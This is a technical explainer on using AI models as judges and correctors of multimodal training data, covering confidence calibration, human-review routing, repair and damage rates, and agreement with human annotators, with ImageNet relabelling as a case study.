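Here *n*ᵍ is the number of examples in a group and *N* is the total. If the four groups were the same size, the error would be (0.33 + 0.46 + 0.38 + 0.06)/4, or 0.31.

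A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, so the true value for the first group could easily be between 0.52 and 0.72, a range that includes the boundary at 0.67. This uncertainty matters little, because the two routes are almost equally good near a boundary. Including approvals in the sample matters more, because they usually make up most of the dataset and any error among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

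*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a check of this kind. From each dataset, one of the researchers examined 25 answers that a judge had marked correct and 25 it had marked incorrect, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 342 of 348 usable answers. The judge could compare each answer with a known correct one, so its task was much easier than checking data without a reference. Because the check sampled both verdicts equally, its results also have to be weighted by how common each verdict is to give an error rate for the whole dataset.

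The test needs repeating for each new dataset, because the share of errors may be different.

### How well multimodal models know when they are wrong

Models are too confident in most tests. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked seven multimodal models to answer multiple-choice questions about images and state a probability for each option. GPT-4o's calibration error was 6 percentage points on MMBench and 22 on MMStar, both general benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, the error was 38 points on MMBench and 48 on a set of difficult professional questions.

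On one benchmark, Qwen's stated confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Formatting may be part of the problem, because the researchers recorded a confidence of 50% whenever a model failed to state one properly.

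Dang and colleagues also measured the probability that each model internally assigned to its chosen answer. On MMBench, GPT-4o's internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 70% for its stated confidence. But these probabilities were badly calibrated on questions about diagrams, with an error of 55 points. Combining the two signals in a formula fitted on a different set of questions with known answers reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MMStar from 22 points to 8.

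Judging seems to be at least as hard as answering. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three multimodal judges with people who scored answers about images from one to five. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score in 83% of cases, but matched the human score only 32% of the time. Each human score came from one annotator, so some mismatches are probably due to annotator error or taste.

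The researchers used half of the human-scored examples to turn each judge's output into a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time. Gemini's ranges averaged 2.85 points on a scale spanning 4 points, which is too wide to be very useful. They were still narrower than the other two judges' ranges, so Gemini's extreme probabilities contained some information despite the overconfidence. The width also depended on the task, and for one of the other judges it went from 2.1 points for questions about aesthetics to 3.5 for infographics. A developer with a mixed dataset should therefore test captions, charts and photographs separately.

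*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%, with more overconfidence on harder questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Small models are worse, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that those with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. If such a model were the judge, a fixed confidence cutoff would filter out very few of its mistakes.

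Models can also be certain where people are divided. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared models with a human panel on 24 pairs of data visualisations. Leading multimodal models were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 pairs, whereas a calibrated model would have been more certain on about 11.

A developer could let the model choose the route instead of asking it for a probability, but models vary widely in how cautious they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models a prediction task and the likely accuracy of a prediction, then asked them whether to act on the prediction or consult a person. GPT-5-mini preferred to act once the accuracy was above roughly 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only at 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a consultation, and letting it reason for longer, raised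 its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. It is simpler to have the judge supply a score, recalibrate that score and apply the routing rule with an ordinary program.

### Reviewing the likeliest errors first

A developer with a fixed budget for human work can skip the cost calculation and have people review the examples most likely to be wrong. The judge only has to rank the examples well, so an overconfident judge may still be good enough. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on new labels written by a model in *ACT as Human*. In their system, ACT, GPT-4o labels every example, then either GPT-4o or a second model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then correct the labels with the highest estimates.

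They tried it on three image collections, two sets of tweets and a set of yes/no questions about radiology images. For each, they set the human budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which would be just enough to fix every error if the ranking were perfect. They then trained a small model on the resulting labels. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate this model was than the same model trained entirely on human labels.

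| Dataset | Share reviewed | GPT-4o's labels only | ACT, ordinary training | ACT, adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11.5% | 7.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21.8% | 10.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 18.0% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Irony (tweets) | 33.8% | 9.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 30.2% | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

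Much of the success comes from the adjusted training. In its simplest form, it gives human-reviewed labels full weight and the others a weight between 0.6 and 1. On the radiology questions, the human corrections alone closed less than one point of the gap, and the adjustment closed nearly all the rest. Results on that dataset varied by up to three points between runs, so the exact contribution of each is uncertain.

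When GPT-4o checked its own work on CIFAR-10, the ranking sent 2,805 of the roughly 5,760 reviews in the budget to labels that were already correct. There were also about 5,760 errors, so people found only around half of them. On Stanford Cars they found about a quarter. Random review would have found far fewer, and many of the remaining errors evidently did little harm to the small models.

Lin and colleagues recommend measuring the labelling model's accuracy on a small human-labelled set, then adding a margin to the budget. A 10% margin nearly closed the gap to human labels on four of the six datasets. They estimate that labelling CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cost $4,000 with people alone and $600 with ACT, including $400 for human review.

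In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to check two existing text-only datasets, and also let the model propose corrections. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, so "every dog barks" becomes a formula meaning "for any *x*, if *x* is a dog, then *x* barks". The researchers checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5% and 42% of them, respectively.

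The judge gives one of three verdicts: "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if the judge is unsure or the sentence has several defensible readings. For "no" and "?", it also writes a replacement. People review malformed output first, then the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. The "?" items come before the "no" items because the replacements for "?" turned out to be less reliable than those for "no".

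With Gemma 4 as the judge, 90% of the formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 20% of the FOLIO items or 5% of the MALLS items. People reviewing the original data in random order would have had to check 76% of either dataset to reach the same accuracy. The model's rewrites account for much of this difference. Only 58% of the MALLS formulas were correct at the start, and correcting 5 of the 100 by hand could raise that to 63% at most, so the other 27 points must have come from rewrites that nobody had reviewed.

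This worked because Gemma was better at the task than whatever had produced the data. When it translated the MALLS sentences from scratch, 86% of its formulas were right. It also flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO as wrong. In a third collection, where every formula was already correct, the system introduced errors into up to 5% of them. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the judge on a small sample before using it on new data.

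The researchers also simulated the reviews using their own corrected answers, so the review figures are for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. But for 9.1% of the FOLIO items, the two people who made those corrections initially disagreed about whether the formula was right. If each of those items had one right answer, one of the two was wrong every time, so their average error rate was at least 4.5%. With the numbers in the earlier example, a reviewer with a 4.5% error rate would be worth asking only when *p* was between about 0.25 and 0.37.

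## Rewriting, re-checking and counting what was repaired

After a caption is flagged, the corrector has to rewrite it, and the rewrite may keep the original error, introduce a new one, or drop a correct detail. A second check can catch some of these failures, but it also makes mistakes, so a developer still needs a way to count how many examples are correct after rewriting.

### What the corrector receives

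A corrector usually receives the image, the original text, a statement of the error and an instruction to change as little as possible. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) uses this format to train a small multimodal model that inserts an error into a correct caption, judges the result and repairs it. In one example, the altered caption mentions five divers, but the image shows four. The repair prompt contains the image, the caption, the verdict, the explanation that there are four divers and an instruction to make "the smallest correction needed". The model changes "five" to "four" and leaves a long description of the diving gear unchanged.

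Small changes are safer because each extra change could introduce a new error. A program can measure the size of a change:

rewriting cost = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version

Changing "a brown dog beside a white fence" to "a black dog beside a white fence" scores 1/7, or 0.14, while an entirely new sentence scores close to 1. Huang and colleagues penalise high scores during training. A developer could also use the score to find rewrites that changed much more than the stated error.

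Some prompts are stricter. The one in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) lists the errors and forbids any other change. *CompoSET* (2026) asks for each edit as a "from" and a "to", with "ok" for every accurate sentence, so a person can check one changed phrase instead of comparing two paragraphs. But a corrector that follows a strict prompt will also carry out the judge's mistakes, for example by deleting the fence if the judge wrongly objects to it.

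A correction depends heavily on how the error is described. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave models 1,645 answers to questions about images and asked them to make corrections using critiques written either by people or by the model itself. They scored each model by the share of wrong answers it fixed minus the share of correct answers it spoiled. GPT-4o scored 76.2 points with human critiques and 28.8 with its own. All 23 models with both scores did better with human critiques, and nine scored below zero with their own. These models are old, and a human critique may sometimes give away the answer, but the gap still suggests that many corrections fail because the critique is poor.

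Other failures happen when the image doesn't show clearly enough what is correct. The model in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) regenerated captions from an image and an existing transcription. It corrected some transcription errors when the visual evidence was clear but repeated others when it was not. The new captions also tended to be shorter than the originals.

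Lost details are hard to catch in a second check. In another example from Huang, Du and Snoek, the original caption describes a person "standing indoors", and the inserted error changes this to "standing outside". The repaired caption restores "indoors" but omits "standing", and the model approves it. This is reasonable, because everything in the new caption is true. A judge that only looks for false statements can't detect missing details, so the re-check needs the old text as well as the new.

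In an audit that used labels from outside the training loop, 55.2% of the model's repairs were faithful and minimal before training and 73.4% were after. The model has 2 billion parameters, and larger ones probably do better. But the captions were easier than many real ones, since each had a single injected error. When the researchers trained the model with two errors per caption, its self-measured repair success fell from 62.7% to 48.6%.

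### Finding an error and fixing it are different abilities

A judge that detects errors well may still correct them poorly. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, tested this with photographs of real spelling mistakes in English and Chinese. One photograph shows a bakery sign that tells customers to use "tongues" to pick up food. A model might notice that the word is odd, but it has to understand the scene to replace it with "tongs".

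GPT-4o scored an F1 of 64.7 at detecting whether an image contained a mistake and 41.6 at correcting every mistake in it. In a smaller comparison, people fully corrected 41 of 50 faulty images and GPT-4o corrected 16.

*ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The last column below shows the share of faulty images each model corrected, divided by the share it detected.

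| Model | Faulty images detected | Faulty images fully corrected | Corrected, as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 26.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 27.2% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 72.0% | 74% |
| Seed-2.0 | 95.3% | 71.2% | 75% |

GPT-5.4 detected far more faulty images than GPT-4o but corrected only slightly more. The two best models detected nearly all the faulty images but failed to correct about a quarter of the ones they detected. In a separate sample of 100 faulty images, people corrected 82, while the best model tested, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected 57. The human figure is rough because only one native speaker per language took part.

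Asking the model to describe the scene first raised the word-level F1 score for correction from 33.1 to 45.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but lowered it from 6.0 to 1.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version. A weak model may describe the scene wrongly and then rely on that description.

The task differs from data correction in that the mistake is in the photograph. If a training example is supposed to transcribe the sign, "tongues" is the right answer, and a corrector that changes it introduces an error. The instructions must therefore specify whether the text should match the image or correct its mistakes.

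### Two judges, a repairer and a re-check

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, report how many examples passed each step of a repair system. They started with 8,386 pairs of image descriptions from an existing dataset. In each pair, one description contains invented details and the other is a rewrite meant to remove them. Training on these pairs teaches a model to favour the rewrite, which helps only if the rewrite is better.

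Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, judged every pair against the image. They were told to approve a pair if the rewrite was clearly more accurate than the worse description, reduced the known error and introduced no important new one. They were also told not to reject a rewrite only for being shorter. A pair was kept if either judge approved it.

This either-judge rule loses fewer good pairs but lets more bad ones through. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good pairs and wrongly approves 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. The system loses a good pair only if both judges reject it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. A bad pair gets through unless both reject it, so 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, of bad pairs survive. Requiring both judges to approve would reduce that to 9% but send 19% of good pairs for needless repair. Alqahtani and colleagues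 do not report how often their judges disagreed, so the rule's real effect is unknown.

When both judges rejected a pair, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight model, rewrote the better description. It received the image, both descriptions, the known errors and the judges' reasons. GPT-4.1-mini then re-checked the new version using the same instructions, and the team dropped any pair that failed this check.

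The team ran the system once with these instructions alone and once with two worked examples added to the judging and re-checking prompts. In the first example, the rewrite reduces the worse description, which has a child with a red umbrella and a dog nearby, to "a child holding an umbrella", and the correct verdict is to approve it. In the second, the rewrite replaces an invented bicycle with an equally unsupported motorcycle and adds a park, so the correct verdict is to reject it.

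| | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs accepted at first | 7,818 | 7,132 |
| Pairs rejected | 568 | 1,254 |
| Pairs repaired | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 | 746 |
| Approved, as a share of repairs | 52% | 70% |
| Approved, as a share of rejected pairs | 43% | 59% |
| Pairs kept in the end | 8,062 | 7,878 |

The two examples more than doubled the number of rejections and tripled the number of approved repairs. The share of repairs that were approved also rose, from 52% to 70%, but this doesn't mean that LLaVA repaired the descriptions better.

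### Why approval does not measure truth

One reason is that the two versions repaired different pairs. The examples led the judges to reject 686 more pairs, some of which may have had little or nothing wrong with them. A good description is easy to "repair" because the corrector can leave it almost unchanged. If the second version rejected all of the first version's 568 pairs and handled them in the same way, it approved 502 of the 590 additional repairs, or 85%. We might expect such a rate if many of the additional pairs were fine to begin with. The examples also changed the re-checker's prompt, so GPT-4.1-mini may have applied a different standard.

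The re-checker also makes mistakes. If a share *s* of repairs are good, and the re-checker approves a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, then

approval rate = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

An approval rate of 52% is consistent with different numbers of good repairs among those approved. If 60% of all repairs are good, the re-checker could be approving 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and about 225 of the 244 approved repairs would be good. If only 40% are good, it could be approving 90% of the good ones and 27% of the bad ones, and about 168 of the 244 would be good.

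Only people could settle which is closer, and Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent human audit. They also sent images to the two OpenAI judges at a low-detail setting, which saves money but may hide small objects or text that the judges need to see.

An approval rate is even harder to interpret when a model reviews its own work. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, had language models rewrite 361,000 answers about images in their own style, without changing the meaning. Each model then reviewed its rewrites, and the original answer stayed in the data if the rewrite failed the review. The three models rejected between 0.22% and 0.97% of their rewrites. Changing the style is easy, so most of the rewrites may have been fine. But a model that misreads a sentence while rewriting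 it may misread it again in the review, and neither step used the image.

### What the repaired data did for training

Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each version of the pairs and compared the resulting models with the original model and with two models trained on all 8,386 pairs without judging or repair. Object HalBench measures how often a model's descriptions mention objects that are not in the image. AMBER also measures invented content, as well as coverage, which is the share of the image's real content that the descriptions mention.

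| Training data | Approved repairs included | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects | AMBER, invented content | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 53.00 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
| All pairs, standard training | 0 | 37.67 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| All pairs, weighted by severity | 0 | 38.00 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Judged without examples | 244 | 36.00 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
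| Judged with two examples | 746 | 40.33 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

On Object HalBench, the model trained on the version with more repairs did worse than the model trained on the other version and than both models trained without repairs. The difference may be chance, because the team trained each model only once. All the Object HalBench scores are multiples of a third of a point, which would fit a test of 300 descriptions. If so, the gap between 36.00 and 40.33 is only 13 descriptions.

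Coverage fell in every trained model, and it fell just as much in those trained without repairs. Most of the loss must therefore come from the original pairs or from the training method. Repairs could still contribute, since a corrector can remove an error by removing the whole detail, as in the umbrella example.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of repair. The judged versions differ from the others in which pairs they contain, how many there are, whether LLaVA rewrote some of them, and how the training treats severe errors. That last difference was probably minor. For each pair, the judged versions minimise

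−log σ(0.1 × (Δ − 0.5*S*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), Δ measures how far training has increased the model's preference for the better description, and *S* is the severity of the error on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the severity term, this is standard training. At the start, when Δ is 0, the term makes the push from even the most severe errors only about 2.5% stronger.

A cleaner test would be to train one model on the accepted pairs alone and another on the accepted pairs plus the approved repairs, for the same number of steps. Repairs make up only 3% of the final data in one version and 9% in the other, so detecting their effect would also require repeated runs.

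### Three rates

The correction rate is the share of all examples that a correction system changed. The repair success rate is the share of wrong examples sent for rewriting that come out right, and the damage rate is the share of correct examples sent for rewriting that come out wrong. Wu and colleagues' score is the repair success rate minus the damage rate, but they sent every answer for correction instead of a selected subset.

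Suppose that *E* examples in a dataset are wrong, and that the judge flags *W* wrong examples and *C* correct ones. If the corrector rewrites them all, with a repair success rate *s* and a damage rate *d*, then

errors left = *E* − *sW* + *dC*

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 1,200 are wrong. The corrector has a repair success rate of 80% and a damage rate of 25%. Two judges each flag 1,400 examples.

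| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong examples flagged | 960 | 480 |
| Correct examples flagged | 440 | 920 |
| Correction rate | 14% | 14% |
| Errors repaired | 768 | 384 |
| Correct examples damaged | 110 | 230 |
| Errors left | 542 | 1,046 |

Judge A's system removes more than half of the errors, while judge B's removes about an eighth, yet both change 14% of the data.

The break-even precision between keeping and rewriting is *d*/(*s* + *d*), which was 26% in the earlier routing example and is 24% here. Judge A's precision is 69% and judge B's is 34%, so rewriting does more good than harm with either judge, though only slightly more with judge B. If the damage rate were 45%, the break-even point would be 36% and judge B's system would add more errors than it removed.

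The effect of a re-check depends on what happens to the rewrites it rejects. Jing and colleagues restored the original text, while Alqahtani and colleagues dropped the pair. If a re-checker approves 90% of good rewrites and 30% of bad ones, the first approach restores the original text for 10% of the good rewrites and 70% of the bad ones, and the second drops those pairs.

| Errors left | Judge A | Judge B |
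|---|---|---|
| No re-check | 542 | 1,046 |
| Re-check, restore the original | 542 | 923 |
| Re-check, delete the example | 331 | 818 |

With judge A, restoring the original after a failed re-check doesn't change the total number of errors, because it prevents 77 cases of damage but also undoes 77 successful repairs. With judge B, it prevents 161 cases of damage and undoes only 38 repairs, because most of the flagged originals were correct. Restoring the original is therefore a good default only when the judge's flags are often false. Deleting examples instead leaves fewer errors with either judge, but the dataset loses 321 examples with judge A and 336 with judge B.

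### Auditing changed and unchanged examples

In real data, nobody knows how many of the flagged items were wrong, but a human audit can estimate the number from two random samples, one of examples the system changed and one of examples it left alone. For each changed example, reviewers see the image and both versions of the text, unlabelled and in random order, and mark each version as right or wrong. For each unchanged example, they mark its only text the same way. The table shows typical results for the two judges, without a re-check.

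| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed examples checked** | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong before, right after | 110 | 55 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 27 | 14 |
| Right before, right after | 47 | 98 |
| Right before, wrong after | 16 | 33 |
| **Unchanged examples checked** | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong | 11 | 33 |

For judge A, the repair success rate is 110/137, or 80%, and the damage rate is 16/63, or 25%. To estimate the errors left in the dataset, the developer scales up each sample separately. Of the 200 examples sampled from the 1,400 changed ones, 43 are wrong after rewriting, which implies 301 errors among all the changed examples. The sample of the 8,600 unchanged examples contains 11 errors, which implies about 237 in that group. The estimated total is 538, close to the true 542.

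Most of the difference between the judges shows up in the original texts, of which 137 were wrong in judge A's sample and 69 in judge B's, and in the unchanged examples. Reviewers who saw only the rewritten texts would find 43 errors with judge A and 47 with judge B, and might conclude that the systems were equally good.

The estimates are rough at this sample size. The repair success rate for judge A could be about 7 percentage points higher or lower, and the damage rate about 11 points. The unchanged examples are the largest source of uncertainty, because each error found there represents more than 20 in the dataset. The 11 errors found in 400 of these examples could mean anywhere from about 130 to 420 among all 8,600. If the developer mainly wants to know how many errors remain, extra checks would be most useful in the unchanged group.

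If a system has several routes, reviewers need a sample from each, since a translation tool and an image-based corrector may damage examples at very different rates. They also need a sample of the rewrites that the re-checker rejected, to estimate how many good repairs were lost. For each rewrite, they should record whether it dropped a correct detail, because an error-free caption can still be a worse training example than the original.

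Some groups of repairs are small enough to check completely. For the version of Alqahtani and colleagues' system without worked examples, one person could read all 244 approved and 229 rejected repairs in a few days. If that person also judged whether each original was wrong, the results would give an actual repair success rate to replace the 52% approval rate.

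## Agreement with people, and cases on which people disagree

A human audit treats the reviewers' answers as the truth, but two reviewers may give different answers for the same image and caption, and sometimes both answers are defensible. A developer who uses people to test a judge therefore needs to know how much those people agree and why they disagree.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a judge and a person each check the same 1,000 captions and each flag 100 as wrong, but they both flag only 40 of the same captions. Their raw agreement is still 88%, because neither flags 840 of the captions.

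| | Person flags | Person accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Judge accepts | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge and the person agree on 880 of 1,000 captions, or 88%. But if the person is right, 60 of the judge's 100 flags are false, and it misses 60 of the 100 errors. A judge that accepted every caption would catch no errors, yet it would agree with the person more often, on 90% of captions.

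Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two flagged captions at the same rates but independently of each other. Each flags 10%, so by chance they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the captions and both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That makes *p*ₑ 0.82, and

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33

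Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is also the score of the judge that accepts everything.

Kappa depends on how common errors are. If the judge and the person had each flagged 500 captions and still disagreed on 120, raw agreement would again be 88%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Comparing kappas from datasets with very different error rates is therefore risky, and the four counts in the table are worth publishing with the result.

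### How well people agree with one another

The kappa to expect from a judge depends on the task, because people agree less on some tasks than on others. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), three people and a language model labelled 58 items from an analysis of a model's internal activity. The average kappa was 0.29 between two people and 0.44 between the model and a person. The model therefore agreed with the people more than they agreed with each other, although 0.44 would look mediocre on its own. The tau of 0.71 for the small critic in VERITAS is similarly hard to interpret without knowing the tau between one person and the others.

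Random mistakes by people are enough to explain how a model can agree with them more than they agree with each other. If each person gives the wrong answer to 20% of yes/no questions, independently of the others, two people agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while a model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the rest. Suppose two people label a scanned page "memo", a third labels it "letter", and the model chooses "memo". When the test leaves out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the person matches neither, so the model wins that page. The model passes if it does at least as well as half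 the annotators, after a small allowance for its lower cost and a check that the result is not due to chance. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, which included two tasks with images.

This test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two annotators. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement must stay reliably above 0.56.

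Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on photographs is weak evidence that a model will pass on charts. Around 100 items were often enough for the test.

A model that repeats a mistake the annotators share, such as filing memos under "letter", will pass the test easily. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test compares it with a typical member of the whole pool. The test is meant for tasks that need one answer per item. When differences between annotators matter, they suggest running it separately for each group.

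### A second look at disputed photographs

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a research group in Prague studied what trained annotators do when a model disagrees with them. The annotators first relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs and rejected the original label on 2,972 of them. When they reviewed those 2,972 again, they saw their team's first answer, the original label, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. The answers appeared in random order, with their sources hidden.

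GPT-4o had given a usable answer that conflicted with the annotators' answer on about half of these photographs, or roughly 1,500. The table shows the results of the second review of these disagreements. The last row and the split between replacing and adding a label were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| Outcome | Annotators first gave one label | Annotators first gave several labels |
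|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's label replaced theirs | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o's label joined theirs | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| They kept their own without GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| They rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators therefore adopted or added GPT-4o's label in about half of the disputes. Where they had first given several labels, GPT-4o's label usually covered something they had overlooked and rarely showed that they were wrong. The 50.6% rate at which trained annotators' corrections proved completely wrong also applies only to the disputed single-label photographs, not to all 1,894 in that group.

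These figures come from unusually hard photographs, on which the annotators had disagreed with the original label and GPT-4o had then disagreed with the annotators, so they don't measure GPT-4o's overall accuracy. Suppose a model and a team of annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and are right about all of them, and each is right on 50 of the other 100. Both are then 95% accurate, although the model is right in only half of the disputes. In its best setting, GPT-4o's answer matched the new label for 82% of the full collection of 31,250 photographs.

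In 16.5% of the single-label disputes, the second look rejected both answers, so the annotators were not right in all of the other half either. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, nevertheless describes that half as cases in which the annotators were right.

### Relabelling 50,000 images while the rules change

Volkov and colleagues extended the work to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Seven annotators trained by the group drew a box around each object and could give it more than one label. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

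The 12% includes the 3.8%, so for almost a third of the wrong labels, no label on the list would be right. A corrector that had to choose from the list would replace one error with another.

In a further 31% of the images, the original label was valid but so was at least one other. A judge that answers without seeing the stored label could name a different valid object and so flag a correct label as wrong. If it did this for half of these images, it would produce about 7,600 false flags, more than the roughly 6,000 labels that are wrong.

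The number of images with several labels also depends on the annotation rules. At first, annotators had to mark every object they could find. In a photograph of a balloon, they labelled a minivan and a car wheel that were recognisable only from their surroundings. Because the labels depended on how hard each person looked, the group limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Four earlier projects had found several labels in only 11% to 22% of images, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule of marking every object.

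Other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face, came up in the annotators' chat or when the group compared several people's answers for the same images. The group added one tag for toys, drawings and other depictions and another for reflections. It also had to revise some classes, such as "ear, spike", which officially means an ear of grain, but most of its photographs show corn. A second round of checking, still under way, applies the final rules to images that annotators labelled under the earlier ones.

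Volkov and colleagues conclude from their experience of annotation and the case study with GPT-4o that people and models together do better than either alone. This is plausible but untested, because neither the experience nor the case study compares people alone, a model alone and the two together on the same images with an independent set of correct answers.

### Four causes of disagreement

The ImageNet photographs show that people can disagree with each other or with a judge for at least four reasons, each of which needs a different response.

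| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A photograph of a suspension bridge has the label "pier" | Replace the label |
| Missing evidence | White cream on a person's skin could be sunscreen or body paint | Look for more evidence, or record the uncertainty |
| Unclear rule | A toy gun appears in a class of guns | Decide the rule and apply it to every such image |
| Real plurality | A woollen cardigan fits both "cardigan" and "wool" | Keep either label, or record both |

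The first is a simple mistake, but the other three produce ambiguous cases, in which competent people with the same evidence can defend different answers.

More evidence sometimes shows that an ambiguous case is a labeling error. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that most people cannot tell from a sidewinder. A reverse image search traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder. A judge with only the image could not have confirmed this. For photographs of white cream on skin, the surroundings are the best clue, since a beach suggests sunscreen and a festival suggests body paint.

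An unclear rule is easier to spot when people answer several small questions instead of one large one. In their earlier work on street scenes, Penquitt and colleagues split "What is a pedestrian?" into questions such as "Is it a human?" and "What is the person doing?" If everyone agrees that the box shows a person riding a bicycle but disagrees on whether that person is a pedestrian, they need a clearer rule, because a better photograph wouldn't settle the question.

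When each person may choose only one label, it is hard to tell whether more than one is right. Suppose that six people choose "cardigan" and four choose "wool". All ten might accept both labels, or each group might think the other is wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with asking people to select every reasonable answer, and finds that forced choice captures less information when a task has more than one reasonable answer.

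### When one new label is the wrong correction

Suppose the stored label for the woollen cardigan is "cardigan", but the judge chooses "wool" and the corrector changes it. The new label is true, so a re-check that tests only whether it fits the image will approve it. But training an ordinary classifier raises the probability of the recorded class and lowers all the others, so the classifier will learn that "cardigan" is wrong for a photograph of a cardigan. If the judge then chooses "cardigan" for the next woollen cardigan, the corrected data will also be less consistent than the original.

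Recording both labels solves this problem. The model then has a separate yes/no target for each class, and the answer to both is yes.

A distribution over labels suits a different case. Its probabilities add up to 1, so "60% cardigan, 40% wool" treats the two as rivals when both are certainly true. It works better for the white cream, which is probably one thing or the other. If 7 of 11 people choose "sunscreen" and 4 choose "body paint", the stored shares *q* are 0.64 and 0.36. Training then minimises

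−(sum over classes of *q* × log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each class. This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the model learns to be 64% sure of sunscreen instead of 100%.

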